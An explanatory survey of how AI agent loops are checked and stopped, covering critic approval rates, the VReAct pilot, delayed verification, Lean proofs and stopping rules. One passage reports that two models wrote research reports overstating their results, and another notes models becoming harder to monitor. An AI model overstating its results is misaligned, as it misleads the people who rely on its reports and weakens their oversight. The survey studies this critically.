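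How much an approval is worth depends on how often the judge approves wrong answers. Suppose 80 per cent of drafts are right and a critic approves 95 per cent of those. If it also approves 20 per cent of the wrong ones, an approved draft is right with probability

(0.80 × 0.95)/(0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20) = 0.95.

If the critic approves 80 per cent of wrong drafts, the probability that an approved draft is correct is 0.83, barely higher than before the check. Resubmission increases the risk of a wrong approval. A critic with an independent 20 per cent chance of approving each wrong draft has an 89 per cent chance of approving at least one of ten wrong drafts. A developer can estimate these rates by giving the critic drafts with known errors, though planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

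### The VReAct pilot

Afoud and Wu tried to separate what program code contributes to checking from what a model judge contributes. Their design, VReAct, adds two kinds of check to a ReAct loop. A "gate" is a check in ordinary code, such as whether an answer is empty or has the wrong type. A "judge" is a model that answers a question code can't settle, such as whether the evidence supports the answer. The controlling software enforces both verdicts, and an agent that uses up its attempts has to decline to answer and give the reason.

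The pilot used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on five questions from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Each question came with twenty paragraphs, about four of which were relevant. Afoud and Wu tested five versions of the agent in 47 runs.

| Version | Runs | Correct | No answer | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Loop with planner | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
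| Loop with gates | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Gates and planner | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Gates, planner and judges | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The agent never chose to stop in any of the 20 runs without checks. Ten runs hit a 12-step cap without the agent submitting an answer. In the other ten, which had no cap, the agent kept calling the same tool until the model's provider refused further requests. With gates and no planner, the agent answered eight times and declined twice, after 3 to 21 steps.

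Gates rejected 24 outputs, and eight of these rejections led to a correction. Judges rejected three outputs, and one of these rejections led to a correction. A "correction" here means that the agent then gave a different answer that passed, whether or not it was right. In the judge's one case, it flagged a placeholder that the agent had submitted instead of an answer, and Afoud and Wu later wrote a gate for this in three lines of code. The judge of plans was less useful. It rejected all five plans it saw, typically because they could not guarantee what a later search would return, which no plan could do.

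The gates may not have caused the difference in how runs ended. The versions with gates also had "guards", which control the loop without judging correctness. When an agent repeats an action, one guard returns the stored result with a warning, which might by itself have stopped the endless tool calls. Afoud and Wu acknowledge this and plan to test guards and gates separately.

The sample is also effectively half its stated size, because the model's settings removed randomness and the second run of each question reproduced the first. The eight correct answers therefore come from only four questions. The paper reports the same exact repetition for the version with gates and a planner, but that cannot be true if only one of that version's ten answers was correct, since each correct answer would have appeared twice.

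In one of that version's failures, the gates passed names that were real and had sources but answered the wrong question. The question asked for the son of an Italian navigator who had explored a certain coast for England, and the right answer was Sebastian Cabot. The agent correctly identified a Mexican birthplace, then named the wrong navigator and went from there to James Cook. Every gate passed each intermediate answer because it was the right type of thing and appeared in a retrieved paragraph.

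Afoud and Wu set out to study confidently wrong answers but found none. The small model either made no progress or answered correctly, so the pilot can't show whether gates or judges would catch such answers. In informal trials with two larger models, confidently wrong answers did appear, and the judge rejected some that had passed every gate. The eight corrections out of nine are therefore weak evidence about systems built on current models, whose outputs are seldom empty or malformed. The council's 20 per cent claim is well formed and has a link, so gates like these would pass it.

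### Corrections that arrive late

Even an accurate verifier can do harm if the group has moved on by the time its verdict arrives. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analyses this with the theory of feedback control. In the simplest case with a delay of two rounds, the group's error x changes as follows:

x(t+1) = x(t) − g·x(t−2).

The strength of the correction, g, combines the verifier's pull with the agents' pull on one another. Both pulls have the same delay in this version of the model.

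Suppose the agents' estimate of the fall in injuries starts 10 percentage points too high, and the earlier estimates were equally wrong. With g = 0.8, the agents each round subtract 80 per cent of the error the verifier measured two rounds earlier. For the first three rounds, the verifier still reports the original error of 10 points, so the agents subtract 8 points each time and end up 14 points too low. The verifier then reports the smaller errors from the way down, so the upward correction also comes late.

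| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, g = 0.4 | 10 | 6 | 2 | −2 | −4.4 | −5.2 | −4.4 | −2.6 | −0.6 |
| Error, g = 0.8 | 10 | 2 | −6 | −14 | −15.6 | −10.8 | 0.4 | 12.9 | 21.5 |

With the weaker correction, the estimate overshoots, but the swings shrink and the next peak is only about 2.5. With the stronger correction, each swing is larger than the last.

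The boundary follows from looking for solutions of the form x(t) = zᵗ, which requires z³ − z² + g = 0. When g reaches 2 sin(π/10) ≈ 0.618, two solutions have size exactly 1, and the error swings forever with a period of ten rounds. For a delay of d rounds, the limit is

2 sin(π/(4d + 2)).

The largest correction gain that keeps the system stable is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one round and about 0.285 with a delay of five. A slow verifier therefore has to make smaller corrections, at least in this model.

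Itkin's experiments don't establish that ordinary fact-checking behaves this way. In one, groups of agents estimated numbers, and the error of Qwen3.6-35B varied about five times as much with a five-round delay as with none. Five of the six models tested showed a clear increase. But a program calculated each correction from the true answer, and the agents were prompted to follow it, so the experiment shows that agents can carry out such a rule but not that they would adopt it themselves.

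A second experiment used 400 factual questions and a model as verifier, again with either no delay or a delay of five rounds. Itkin could not determine whether the delay made errors more or less variable, mainly because the agents often declined to answer, and a refusal is neither right nor wrong. They declined in about 27 per cent of the later responses on one set of questions and 12 per cent on the other.

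The two tasks also differ in kind, because an estimate can swing from too high to too low, whereas an agent that corrects the date of a speed limit doesn't overshoot the correct date. Itkin shows that errors which can't go below zero may still oscillate if something keeps pushing the group towards the wrong answer, so oscillation remains possible here but undemonstrated. A simple precaution is to record which draft each objection refers to, so that the software can drop objections to sentences the writer has already changed.

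### Formal proofs and open-ended research

Some of the longest recent runs by agent teams produced work that no person could read in full but that needs very little trust. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, following a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof from the 1990s. One researcher occasionally told them which parts to do first.

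In 1993, several mathematicians had spent two months intensively reviewing Wiles's own proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when one reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles a year to repair. The new proof in Lean is vastly longer, but a sceptic needs to examine only a few things. Lean's small kernel checks the steps, so they don't need a chain of judges checking one another. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and contains no placeholders for missing arguments. Another program confirmed that the theorem proved matches the one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics.

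*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Barry Zhang, Tianyi Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of 1,000 agents later reproduced the result, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the newer models needed 30 hours. A reader has no more reason to doubt a proof written by 1,000 agents than one written by a single agent, because the kernel checks both in the same way.

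Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports a still larger project, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's engineers and mathematicians, wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work also found a problem in a published argument for one of the component theorems. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes the problem and the different route they took to avoid it. The final statement is harder to check than Fermat's because it depends on definitions of several families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. If one definition were wrong, the kernel would accept a valid proof of a different theorem.

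A proof checker doesn't keep agents focused or coordinated, though. Anthropic's first attempts at formalising Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The kernel could reject a bad proof, but it gave no guidance on which theorem to prove next. A formal proof of a known theorem also doesn't add to mathematics. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, the mathematician with a grant to formalise the same theorem says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

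Open-ended research has gone less well. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Epoch could identify the overstatement because it had measured the gains itself. Someone with only the reports would have been in the same position as the council's critic. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

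Reading the agents' transcripts is a weak substitute for such checks, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Comparing the proofs with the research doesn't isolate the effect of checking, because the tasks and models also differed. The agents that formalised the two theorems had human proofs to follow, while those in the research studies had to find something new. But novelty can't fully explain the difference. Anthropic contrasts its Fermat project with AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics, and says that Claude often writes Lean alongside its own new results and seems to use the partial proofs to test its ideas. An agent developing a training method can also test its ideas, but each test is an experiment that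 costs money and gives a noisy result, and no proof kernel rejects a report that claims more than the experiments found.

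## When should a loop stop?

A checker can reject a draft, but the developer still has to decide how long the loop continues after a rejection. Ideally, it would stop when the expected benefit of another round fell below the cost of that round. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TUMIX*, write this as

E[Aᵣ₊₁ − Aᵣ] ≤ λ × (cost of the round),

where Aᵣ is the accuracy after round r, and λ sets how much accuracy a unit of cost is worth. Nobody can observe the left-hand side during a run, because it depends on a draft that doesn't exist yet and a right answer that nobody has. Practical rules therefore use something that software can observe.

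| Rule | What it guarantees | Stops too early if | Stops too late if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap on rounds, time or money | The run ends | A hard task needs more | An easy task was finished long before |
| Model's own declaration | Nothing | The model is overconfident | The model never declares that it has finished |
| Critic's approval | A model accepted the draft | The critic is lenient | The critic asks for something impossible |
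| No further change in the output | The last drafts are similar | The writer is stuck on a wrong answer | The wording keeps changing but the content doesn't |
| No further gain in quality | The measured score has stopped rising | A noisy score dips by chance | The score rewards something readers don't need |
| Passed external check | The output has the property checked | The check covers too little | No draft can pass |
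| Admission of failure | Users don't mistake the result for a success | The agent gives up on a solvable task | The agent gives up only after spending the whole budget |

### Why a counter always ends the loop

Only the cap is certain to end a run. Suppose the cap is T rounds and the program keeps a counter that no model output can change:

1. The counter starts at 0.
2. Before each round, the program compares the counter with T. If they are equal, it leaves the loop.
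3. Otherwise it adds 1 to the counter and runs the round.

Every round adds 1 to the counter, so after T rounds the counter equals T. The program then leaves the loop at the next comparison, before round T + 1 starts. This holds whatever the models write, even if a critic never approves anything or an attacker has written a web page to prolong the run.

The proof shows that the number of rounds is limited, but each round also has to finish. If a model call hangs, the counter stops advancing, so every call needs a time limit. Any loop inside a round needs its own cap, and the counter has to cover the whole repeated path.

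A program can have exits besides the cap, because they can only end the loop sooner. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) proves termination for a loop with three other exits and a cap that no setting can switch off. The order of the checks still matters. In the paper's simplified code, the stopping function returns "continue" in round 1 before checking the cap, so it would allow a second round even with a cap of one. The full algorithm avoids this because the loop around the function has its own limit.

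The proof would hold even if the writer produced random letters, so a cap guarantees nothing about quality. Any single cap will also be wrong for some tasks. In *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026), two agents wrote and refined formulas for how materials deform. On skin data, average accuracy rose in every round of refinement. On brain tissue data, it rose slightly after the first refinement and not after the second. On rubber data, the agents had a very accurate formula early on. A cap low enough for rubber would have stopped the work on skin too soon.

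### Letting a model decide

A model can adapt the number of rounds to the question. In TUMIX, fifteen agents with different combinations of code and web search answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. After each round, a model decides whether to continue. Compared with refinement without early stopping, this rule used 49 per cent of the model calls and kept nearly the same peak accuracy. It also did better than stopping once the majority answer had stayed the same for two rounds. However, Chen and colleagues required at least two rounds, because the model was overconfident and otherwise often stopped too early.

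In *ATLAS*, Qin, Cao and Xie (2026) let a model request up to eight independent solutions, one at a time, and decide when to stop. On graduate-level science questions, it requested about two on average and got 85.9 per cent right, compared with 83.3 per cent for a single attempt. In 88.9 per cent of the runs they analysed, it stopped exactly when right answers first formed a majority. But they left out runs in which right answers never formed a majority, where a decision to stop is most likely to be wrong.

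In both systems, the deciding model could compare several answers. A model that judges only its own progress may never stop, like the unchecked agent in the VReAct pilot.

A critic can approve a draft too soon or not at all. Qin and colleagues also tested Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own draft, with and without permission to stop early. When allowed to stop, it often accepted its first draft, and it scored 53 per cent on a set of very hard exam questions, compared with 58 per cent when it had to use all its rounds. Its scores were also 1.7 percentage points lower on programming and 2.5 lower on the science questions, but 0.3 higher on visual puzzles. Judging by the percentages, each of the three drops amounts to only three to five questions. By contrast, the critic in Shrivastava's experiment never ended a run early.

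### Stopping when the meaning settles

Shrivastava tested whether a program could stop a loop by measuring how much each draft differs in meaning from the one before. A writer answers a question from about four passages, a critic comments using the same passages, and the writer revises, for up to six rounds. A small embedding model converts each draft into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If θ is the angle between two successive embeddings, the distance between the drafts is

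d = 1 − cos θ.

The distance is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction, and it can't exceed 2. The loop stops when the distance has been below 0.06 twice in a row. This two-round patience window keeps one small revision from ending the run by chance. Distances fell on average over the rounds, but fell at every step in only about 5 per cent of runs.

One test question was whether Cypress and Ajuga are both genera (groups of related species). The reference answer is no.

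| Round | Words in the draft | Distance from previous draft | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | – | 0.54 |
| 2 | 82 | 0.144 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 110 | 0.027 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 162 | 0.007 | 0.62 |

The distances in rounds 3 and 4 are both below 0.06, so the loop stops after round 4 and skips two rounds. Shrivastava describes those two rounds as wasted, although a later draft scored 0.66, higher than any of the first four. The writer had also turned a yes-or-no answer into 162 words. The distances would have been just as small if the writer had kept repeating a wrong answer.

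To compare stopping rules, Shrivastava generated all six drafts for each of 60 test questions and applied every rule to the same drafts, so differences between rules can't come from chance variation in the drafts. Llama 3.1 8B wrote, critiqued and judged the drafts. The quality score, from 0 to 1, combines four of the judge's ratings, including one for whether the passages support the answer.

| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Change in quality score |
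|---|---|---|---|
| Always six rounds (score 0.670) | 6.0 | – | – |
| Critic's approval | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Meaning has settled | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| First draft only | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Approval, settled meaning or no gain in quality | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Best-scoring round, picked afterwards | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

Stopping the loop once the meaning stopped changing cut token use by 38 per cent, with almost no change in the score. A fixed cap of three rounds cut it by 53 per cent and did equally well. The experiment shows that six rounds were too many for these questions, but it does not show that measuring meaning works better than choosing a lower cap.

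The first draft scored 0.030 higher than the sixth. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.17), but a statistical test ruled out the first draft being worse by more than 0.02. The same test could not rule out a loss of that size for the meaning-based rule, because the judge's scores varied too much.

The critic's approval never ended the loop early. In the simplified code, the program detects approval only if the feedback begins with a particular word, so the critic may have been too strict or may not have followed this format.

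Judging the quality of every draft more than doubled token use, even though those runs were the shortest apart from the fixed single draft. Six rounds without judging used about 11,000 tokens, while 2.4 rounds with judging used about 25,000. The quality rule also stops as soon as a score fails to rise. If two drafts are equally good and the judge's errors are random, the second will score lower about half the time, so the rule can easily stop a loop that is still improving. The judge also had the reference answer, which a deployed system would not have.

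The experiment covers one small model and one set of questions with short answers, which often leave little to revise. The same model wrote and judged the drafts, so it may have missed its own errors when scoring them. Later rounds might help more with a long report, where each draft can add evidence.

### Choosing the best round

Picking the best of the six drafts afterwards raised the score by 0.115. Shrivastava concludes that a much better draft often exists and that identifying it is the main unsolved problem. But Shrivastava used the same judge's score to pick the best draft and to measure its quality, which exaggerates the gain.

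Suppose all six drafts were equally good and the judge's errors were independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. The highest of the six scores would exceed the average by about 1.27σ. If σ were 0.09, this effect alone would produce a gain of about 0.115. Having a second judge score the drafts the first one picked would give a fairer estimate.

TUMIX provides better evidence that systems overlook good answers, because its questions have known answers. At least one of the agents' answers was right on at least 65 per cent of 2,500 very hard exam questions, but the system's final accuracy levelled off at about 34 per cent. Some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses. The share of questions with at least one right answer also fell from round to round, as agents gave up right answers while moving towards agreement. A system that keeps only its latest drafts can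 therefore lose a right answer permanently.

Selection is easier when a program can measure each candidate. In *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* (2026), language models rewrote constraint models, which are formal descriptions of problems such as timetabling for a solver to work on. A single rewrite improved results on 64 of 150 test problems, and picking the best of five independent rewrites improved results on 101. An agent that diagnosed and repaired its rewrites had no clear advantage over picking the best of five with the same checks. The program compared the candidates on only three training problems and often missed the best one.

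Iteration did better in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), where a language model wrote reward functions, the formulas that score a learning program's behaviour during training. On one task, revising the function after test runs scored 97.6 per cent, while picking the best of three independent functions scored 92.3 per cent. On a second task the scores were 86.7 and 60.1 per cent, and on a third both methods scored 24.3 per cent. The tasks in the two papers differ too much to say when revision will beat selection, but both systems ran their candidates instead of asking a model which one looked best.

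### Watching beliefs and evidence

Agents can settle on the same wording without having good reasons for it. Chang and Chang (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence*, or MACI, therefore measure agreement and evidence separately. Two agents debate a question, and in each round they give a probability for every possible answer and cite passages. A moderator program then calculates:

- **Disagreement.** The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agents' probabilities is 0 if they are identical and 1 if the agents have no possible answer in common.
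- **Information gain.** This is the fall in entropy since the last round. Entropy measures how widely the agents' combined probabilities are spread over different answers.

The debate stops when neither measure has improved much for a set number of rounds in a row (two by default) and the cited evidence is relevant enough. It also stops if the budget runs out or the arguments stay poor.

On 1,500 medical cases, MACI's first diagnosis was right 77.8 per cent of the time, compared with 74.1 per cent for a debate in which the agents stayed equally combative throughout. MACI averaged 2.7 rounds instead of 3.3 and used 19 per cent fewer tokens. But besides using a stopping rule, MACI made the agents less combative over time, filtered out weak evidence and gave more weight to agents with better arguments. Chang and Chang tested MACI without each of these features but never changed only the stopping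 rule, so its contribution is unknown.

One of their examples also conflicts with the rule. In a dengue fever case, disagreement fell from 0.56 to 0.37 and then to 0.02, and the debate stopped there. The last drop is a large improvement, so under the rule as stated, the debate should have continued. Chang and Chang also offer a proof that debates end, but it assumes that each agent moves towards the average belief and that the program rejects any step that increases disagreement. Real models may not behave this way, so in practice only the budget guarantees an end.

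Eze (2026), in *Beyond Self-Critique*, tracks individual claims instead of overall beliefs. The system, VerifyAgent, checks research hypotheses against published abstracts. It keeps a list of claims, each marked as supported, contested, refuted or unknown, and has to attach a quotation to every supported one. An advocate looks for support, a sceptic raises objections, and an arbitrator updates the list. The system then asks its user about unresolved claims and updates the list again. It stops when the "belief delta" falls below 0.10:

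ΔB = (claims whose status or confidence changed) / (number of claims in the longer list).

The program compares the lists from before and after the update, and counts a change in confidence only if it exceeds 0.10. With 20 claims, one changed claim gives a ΔB of 0.05 and ends the loop, while two give 0.10 and start another round. Eze acknowledges that the measure can understate change. The program matches claims by exact wording and doesn't count added or dropped claims, so ΔB would be zero if the agents reworded all 20 claims and reversed half of them.

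Eze tested the rule on 40 hypotheses with DeepSeek-R1-32B. Runs with the rule used an average of 8.3 model calls, compared with 19.5 for runs fixed at three rounds. By Eze's measure, 62.5 per cent of the three-round runs continued after the claims had settled, while none of the runs with the rule did. But runs with the rule averaged only 1.05 rounds, so the rule behaved almost exactly like a one-round cap, which used 8.0 calls and also never ran too long.

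The runs were short because a simulated user replied to every question that it had no additional context. In 36 of the 40 runs, ΔB was zero after the first round. Eze classifies a stop as premature if more than 30 per cent of the claims are still unresolved. By that measure, 77.5 per cent of runs with the rule stopped prematurely, compared with 87.5 per cent with one round and 85.0 per cent with three. Since two more rounds made so little difference, continuing would probably not have resolved many claims without new evidence. The rule detected that no new information was arriving, but the test can't show whether it would detect when the system had enough information.

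### How long to wait for an external check

A loop that ends only when an external check passes returns an output that has the property checked. The developer still has to decide how many attempts to allow. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) estimates this number for a system that writes programs and proves them correct. The system has to complete four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding statements that stay true throughout each loop in the code, and passing a final check by an automatic solver. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and after a failure the system tries the same stage again.

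Let W be the expected number of attempts at one stage. The first attempt always takes place. With probability 1 − δ it fails, and the expected wait starts again from the beginning. Therefore

W = 1 + (1 − δ)W, which gives W = 1/δ.

The expected total for four stages is

1/δ + 1/δ + 1/δ + 1/δ = 4/δ.

If each attempt has an even chance of success (δ = 0.5), the system needs an average of two attempts per stage and eight in total. The paper also gives a second formula, (4 − 3δ)/δ, which yields five attempts for the same δ and contradicts its own theorem.

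4/δ is the average number of attempts, not an upper limit on a single run, despite the paper's title. With δ = 0.5 the average is eight, but a cap of eight attempts would stop about 36 per cent of the runs that would eventually have succeeded. A cap of 17 would stop less than 1 per cent of them.

The formula fails if the model cannot solve a stage. With δ = 0, the equation becomes W = 1 + W, which has no finite solution, and the system retries the stage forever. Even a few impossible tasks make the estimate wrong. Suppose a model passes a stage half the time on nine tasks out of ten, but never on the tenth. It succeeds on 45 per cent of first attempts, so the formula predicts an average of 2.2 attempts. The true average is infinite because the tenth task never finishes.

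Dantas and colleagues draw example values of δ, between 0.36 and 0.88, from published success rates. Most such rates are averages over many problems, some of which may be impossible for the model. The theorem also assumes that δ stays the same after every failure. An error message may improve the next attempt, while Sinha and colleagues found that a history full of mistakes can make it worse.

The paper reports more than 90,000 trials, all of which reached verification. The trials used a random number generator built on the theorem's own assumptions, with no language model or proof tool, and together took about a tenth of a second. They confirm the arithmetic but can't show whether real systems behave like the model.

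### Stopping with an admission of failure

Repeated failure is evidence that a task may be impossible for the system. Suppose one task in ten is impossible and each attempt at the others succeeds half the time. After five failures in a row, the probability that the task is impossible has risen from 10 per cent to

0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5⁵) ≈ 0.78.

Giving up at this point would abandon about 3 per cent of the solvable tasks. Whether that is acceptable depends on the resources another attempt would use and the value of a success.

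*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends five independent conditions for stopping a loop: a verifier confirms the goal, the loop reaches its cap, the budget runs out, several rounds bring no measurable change, or an error occurs that no retry can fix. Only the first counts as success. If the loop stalls, the program should save its state and hand the task to a person or a higher-level agent. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) likewise recommends naming each way a loop can end, so that an error never counts as success. It also requires a person's approval before any action that can't be undone. These recommendations are engineering advice, and *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* makes no empirical claims of its own.

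Recording why a loop stopped matters because a program that reaches its cap usually still has a draft, and it may deliver that draft as if the critic had approved it. Labeling the draft as unfinished informs the user but doesn't improve the draft. Systems can also give up too easily, as the VReAct agent did when it had both gates and a planner.

For the council's report, the software could stop looking for monthly injury counts after two searches find none. It would then deliver the report marked as unapproved, with the critic's objection and a list of the records the writer searched. A councillor could drop the demand for monthly figures or ask the towns for them, but the writer and critic could do neither by revising the draft again.

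## Can knowledge and structure fixed in advance reduce the need for iteration?

A developer could have stopped the council's critic from repeatedly asking for monthly injury counts by listing, before the run, the figures that towns publish and letting the critic ask only for those. Such a list is a structured prior, meaning knowledge or constraints fixed before a run that limit what agents may do or conclude. Because the list leaves agents fewer options, they should need fewer steps. It also gives a checker something to compare each step with.

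A prior on content concerns the subject of the task. Examples are the list of published figures and a graph of the dependencies between parts of a computer service. The worked examples that improved models' guesses about students' grades had a similar effect. A prior on process concerns how the agents work, including the order of the stages, each agent's role, the form of its messages and which steps may follow which. For example, the software could accept an objection only if the critic names a sentence in the draft and picks one of four permitted faults.

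In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence comes in. Bayes' rule gives

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a fault lies in one of 64 components, all equally likely, and each test halves the number of candidates. Finding the fault takes six tests. If a dependency graph rules out all but eight components, it takes three. A prior on process is Bayesian only in a looser sense. It makes no component more likely to be at fault, but it reflects a belief about which procedures tend to work.

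### How a dependency graph guides an investigation

Jha and colleagues built Explanations over Graphs (EoG), a system for diagnosing the breakdowns in ITBench. It starts with a graph of a computer service's components and their dependencies. Ordinary software decides what to inspect next, and a language model judges one component at a time:

1. The software puts every component with an alert on a list.
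2. It takes one component off the list and collects its logs, measurements and recent changes, the names of its neighbours in the graph, and any messages from them.
3. The model labels the component as healthy, as the origin of the fault, as a symptom of a fault elsewhere, or as undecided. It also names components that could explain the problem, and the software adds these to the list.
4. If the label has changed, the software sends the new label and a summary of the evidence to the neighbours and puts them back on the list.
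5. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 until the list is empty or a budget of inspections runs out.
6. It reports each origin that no other origin explains.

If a component's label keeps changing, the software marks it as undecided. By default, the software inspects each component at most five times, so the investigation always ends.

In one of their examples, an online shop's frontend calls a gateway, the gateway calls a processor, and the processor calls a database. During a flash sale the database runs out of memory, and an alert fires at the gateway. At the gateway, the model finds failed calls to the processor. It then finds timeouts at the processor and the memory error at the database, which looks like the origin. An operator who stopped here would restart the database, and its memory would soon fill up again.

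EoG inspects the database again, this time with traffic figures, which show requests from the processor 30 per cent above normal. The model relabels the database as a symptom. EoG sends the new label back to the processor, where it finds more traffic from the gateway, and then to the gateway, where it finds more from the frontend. The frontend's logs show the flash sale, and the model labels the frontend as the origin.

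Jha and colleagues call this semantic belief propagation, after a method in which the nodes of a graph exchange probabilities. EoG's nodes exchange labels and text instead, so the original method's mathematical guarantees don't apply. In the example, the messages alone weren't enough, because the first inspection of the database had lacked the traffic figures.

### What the graph added

The experiment compared EoG with an unguided ReAct agent on 35 incidents, with three runs each. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of true causes found with the share of named causes that were right. They count only success in at least two of the three runs. Input token counts are averages per run.

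| Model | Unguided score | EoG score | Unguided input tokens | EoG input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 8.6 | 86.1 | 779,000 | 1,837,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.7 | 79.4 | 230,000 | 1,751,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6 | 83.0 | 1,021,000 | 2,641,000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3 | 92.1 | 5,376,000 | 3,390,000 |

The paper's headline result, a sevenfold average gain, is the average of the four ratios, and two models with very low starting scores account for most of it. The average score rose from 29.3 to 85.2, a little less than threefold, and the model that scored highest without guidance improved by about a quarter.

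With EoG, three of the four models processed more than twice as much input text, although the output of all four was much shorter. The graph seems to have replaced haphazard exploration with systematic inspection, which does not always reduce the amount of input.

The unguided agent could consult the same dependency graph and had more tools, so access to the graph can't explain the difference. Explaining the procedure wasn't enough either. When the researchers put EoG's algorithm into the agent's prompt and left the agent to carry it out, GPT-5.1 found the cause in most of its runs for only 2.9 per cent of incidents, and Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 did so for none. The agents had to diagnose the fault while also tracking the list, the messages and the labels, and software does that tracking far more reliably.

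Message passing contributed less than the controlled search. For GPT-5.1, the share of true causes found in most runs rose from 11.4 per cent without guidance to 82.9 per cent with the search alone, and to 88.6 per cent with messages as well. For Gemini 3 Flash, it rose from 74.3 to 85.7 and then to 94.3 per cent. EoG also filtered events before the investigation and gave the model expert rules, such as one that a component in which nothing changed can't be the origin. The experiment therefore tests several priors together, and the graph's own share of the gain is unknown.

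### Changing only the coordination

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* proposes that developers specify a system's coordination separately from its agents and their information. The specification has seven parts: the agents and the form of their inputs and outputs, who may message whom, who decides, when agents act, how the system combines their outputs, when it stops, and how it handles failures. A researcher can then change the coordination while keeping the model, tools and basic prompt the same.

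The paper tests five arrangements on 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the probabilities without web search, and all the events were decided after its training data ended. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25.

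| Arrangement | Brier score | Tokens per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline of three stages | 0.153 | 55,253 | $0.36 |
| Three independent forecasts, combined | 0.159 | 15,362 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | 0.162 | 49,215 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 36,015 | $0.23 |
| Rounds until the agents agree | 0.181 | 15,113 | $0.10 |
| Market price, for comparison | 0.152 | – | – |

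None of the ten pairwise differences in accuracy was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence was strongest against making agents continue until they agreed, and the researchers estimate that about 500 questions would settle this. Costs differed much more clearly, with independent forecasts costing less than a third as much as the pipeline and scoring only 0.006 worse.

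The researchers also predicted how each arrangement would fail, and they generously count three of their five predictions as upheld. For the agents that had to agree, they correctly predicted poor discrimination between likely and unlikely events. But they also predicted a very low calibration error relative to the point of agreement, and the measured calibration error was the highest of the five arrangements. The study has no single-agent condition, so it can't show whether any of these structures is better than no structure.

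Developers should test the limits they specify. Each question had a safety budget of 12,000 tokens, and according to the paper, no arrangement triggered it. Yet even the arrangement that used the fewest tokens averaged more than 15,000, so the budget can't have worked as described.

### Checking a specification before the run

A written specification can also be checked before any agent starts work. *Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) describes a system that takes a task in ordinary language and designs a team of agents for it. A planner divides the task among the agents and gives each one a contract that states its inputs, its required outputs and how to verify the result.

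The system then runs two checks. A static check confirms that each agent's code is well formed and that the agent can start. In a behavioural check, a model simulates the agent on typical inputs and judges whether the outputs would satisfy the contract. When a check fails, the system returns to the stage that probably caused the failure. For example, if an agent lacks necessary facts, the system repeats the search for reference material instead of redesigning the whole team.

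Similar checks continue during the run. Suppose a program should report whether two numbers differ by less than a threshold, but the code also accepts numbers that differ by exactly the threshold. If the agent that analysed the request never mentioned the strict limit, the system reruns that agent. If the analysis was right and the programming agent ignored it, the system reruns only the programming agent. If no existing agent could fix the problem, the system redesigns that part of the team.

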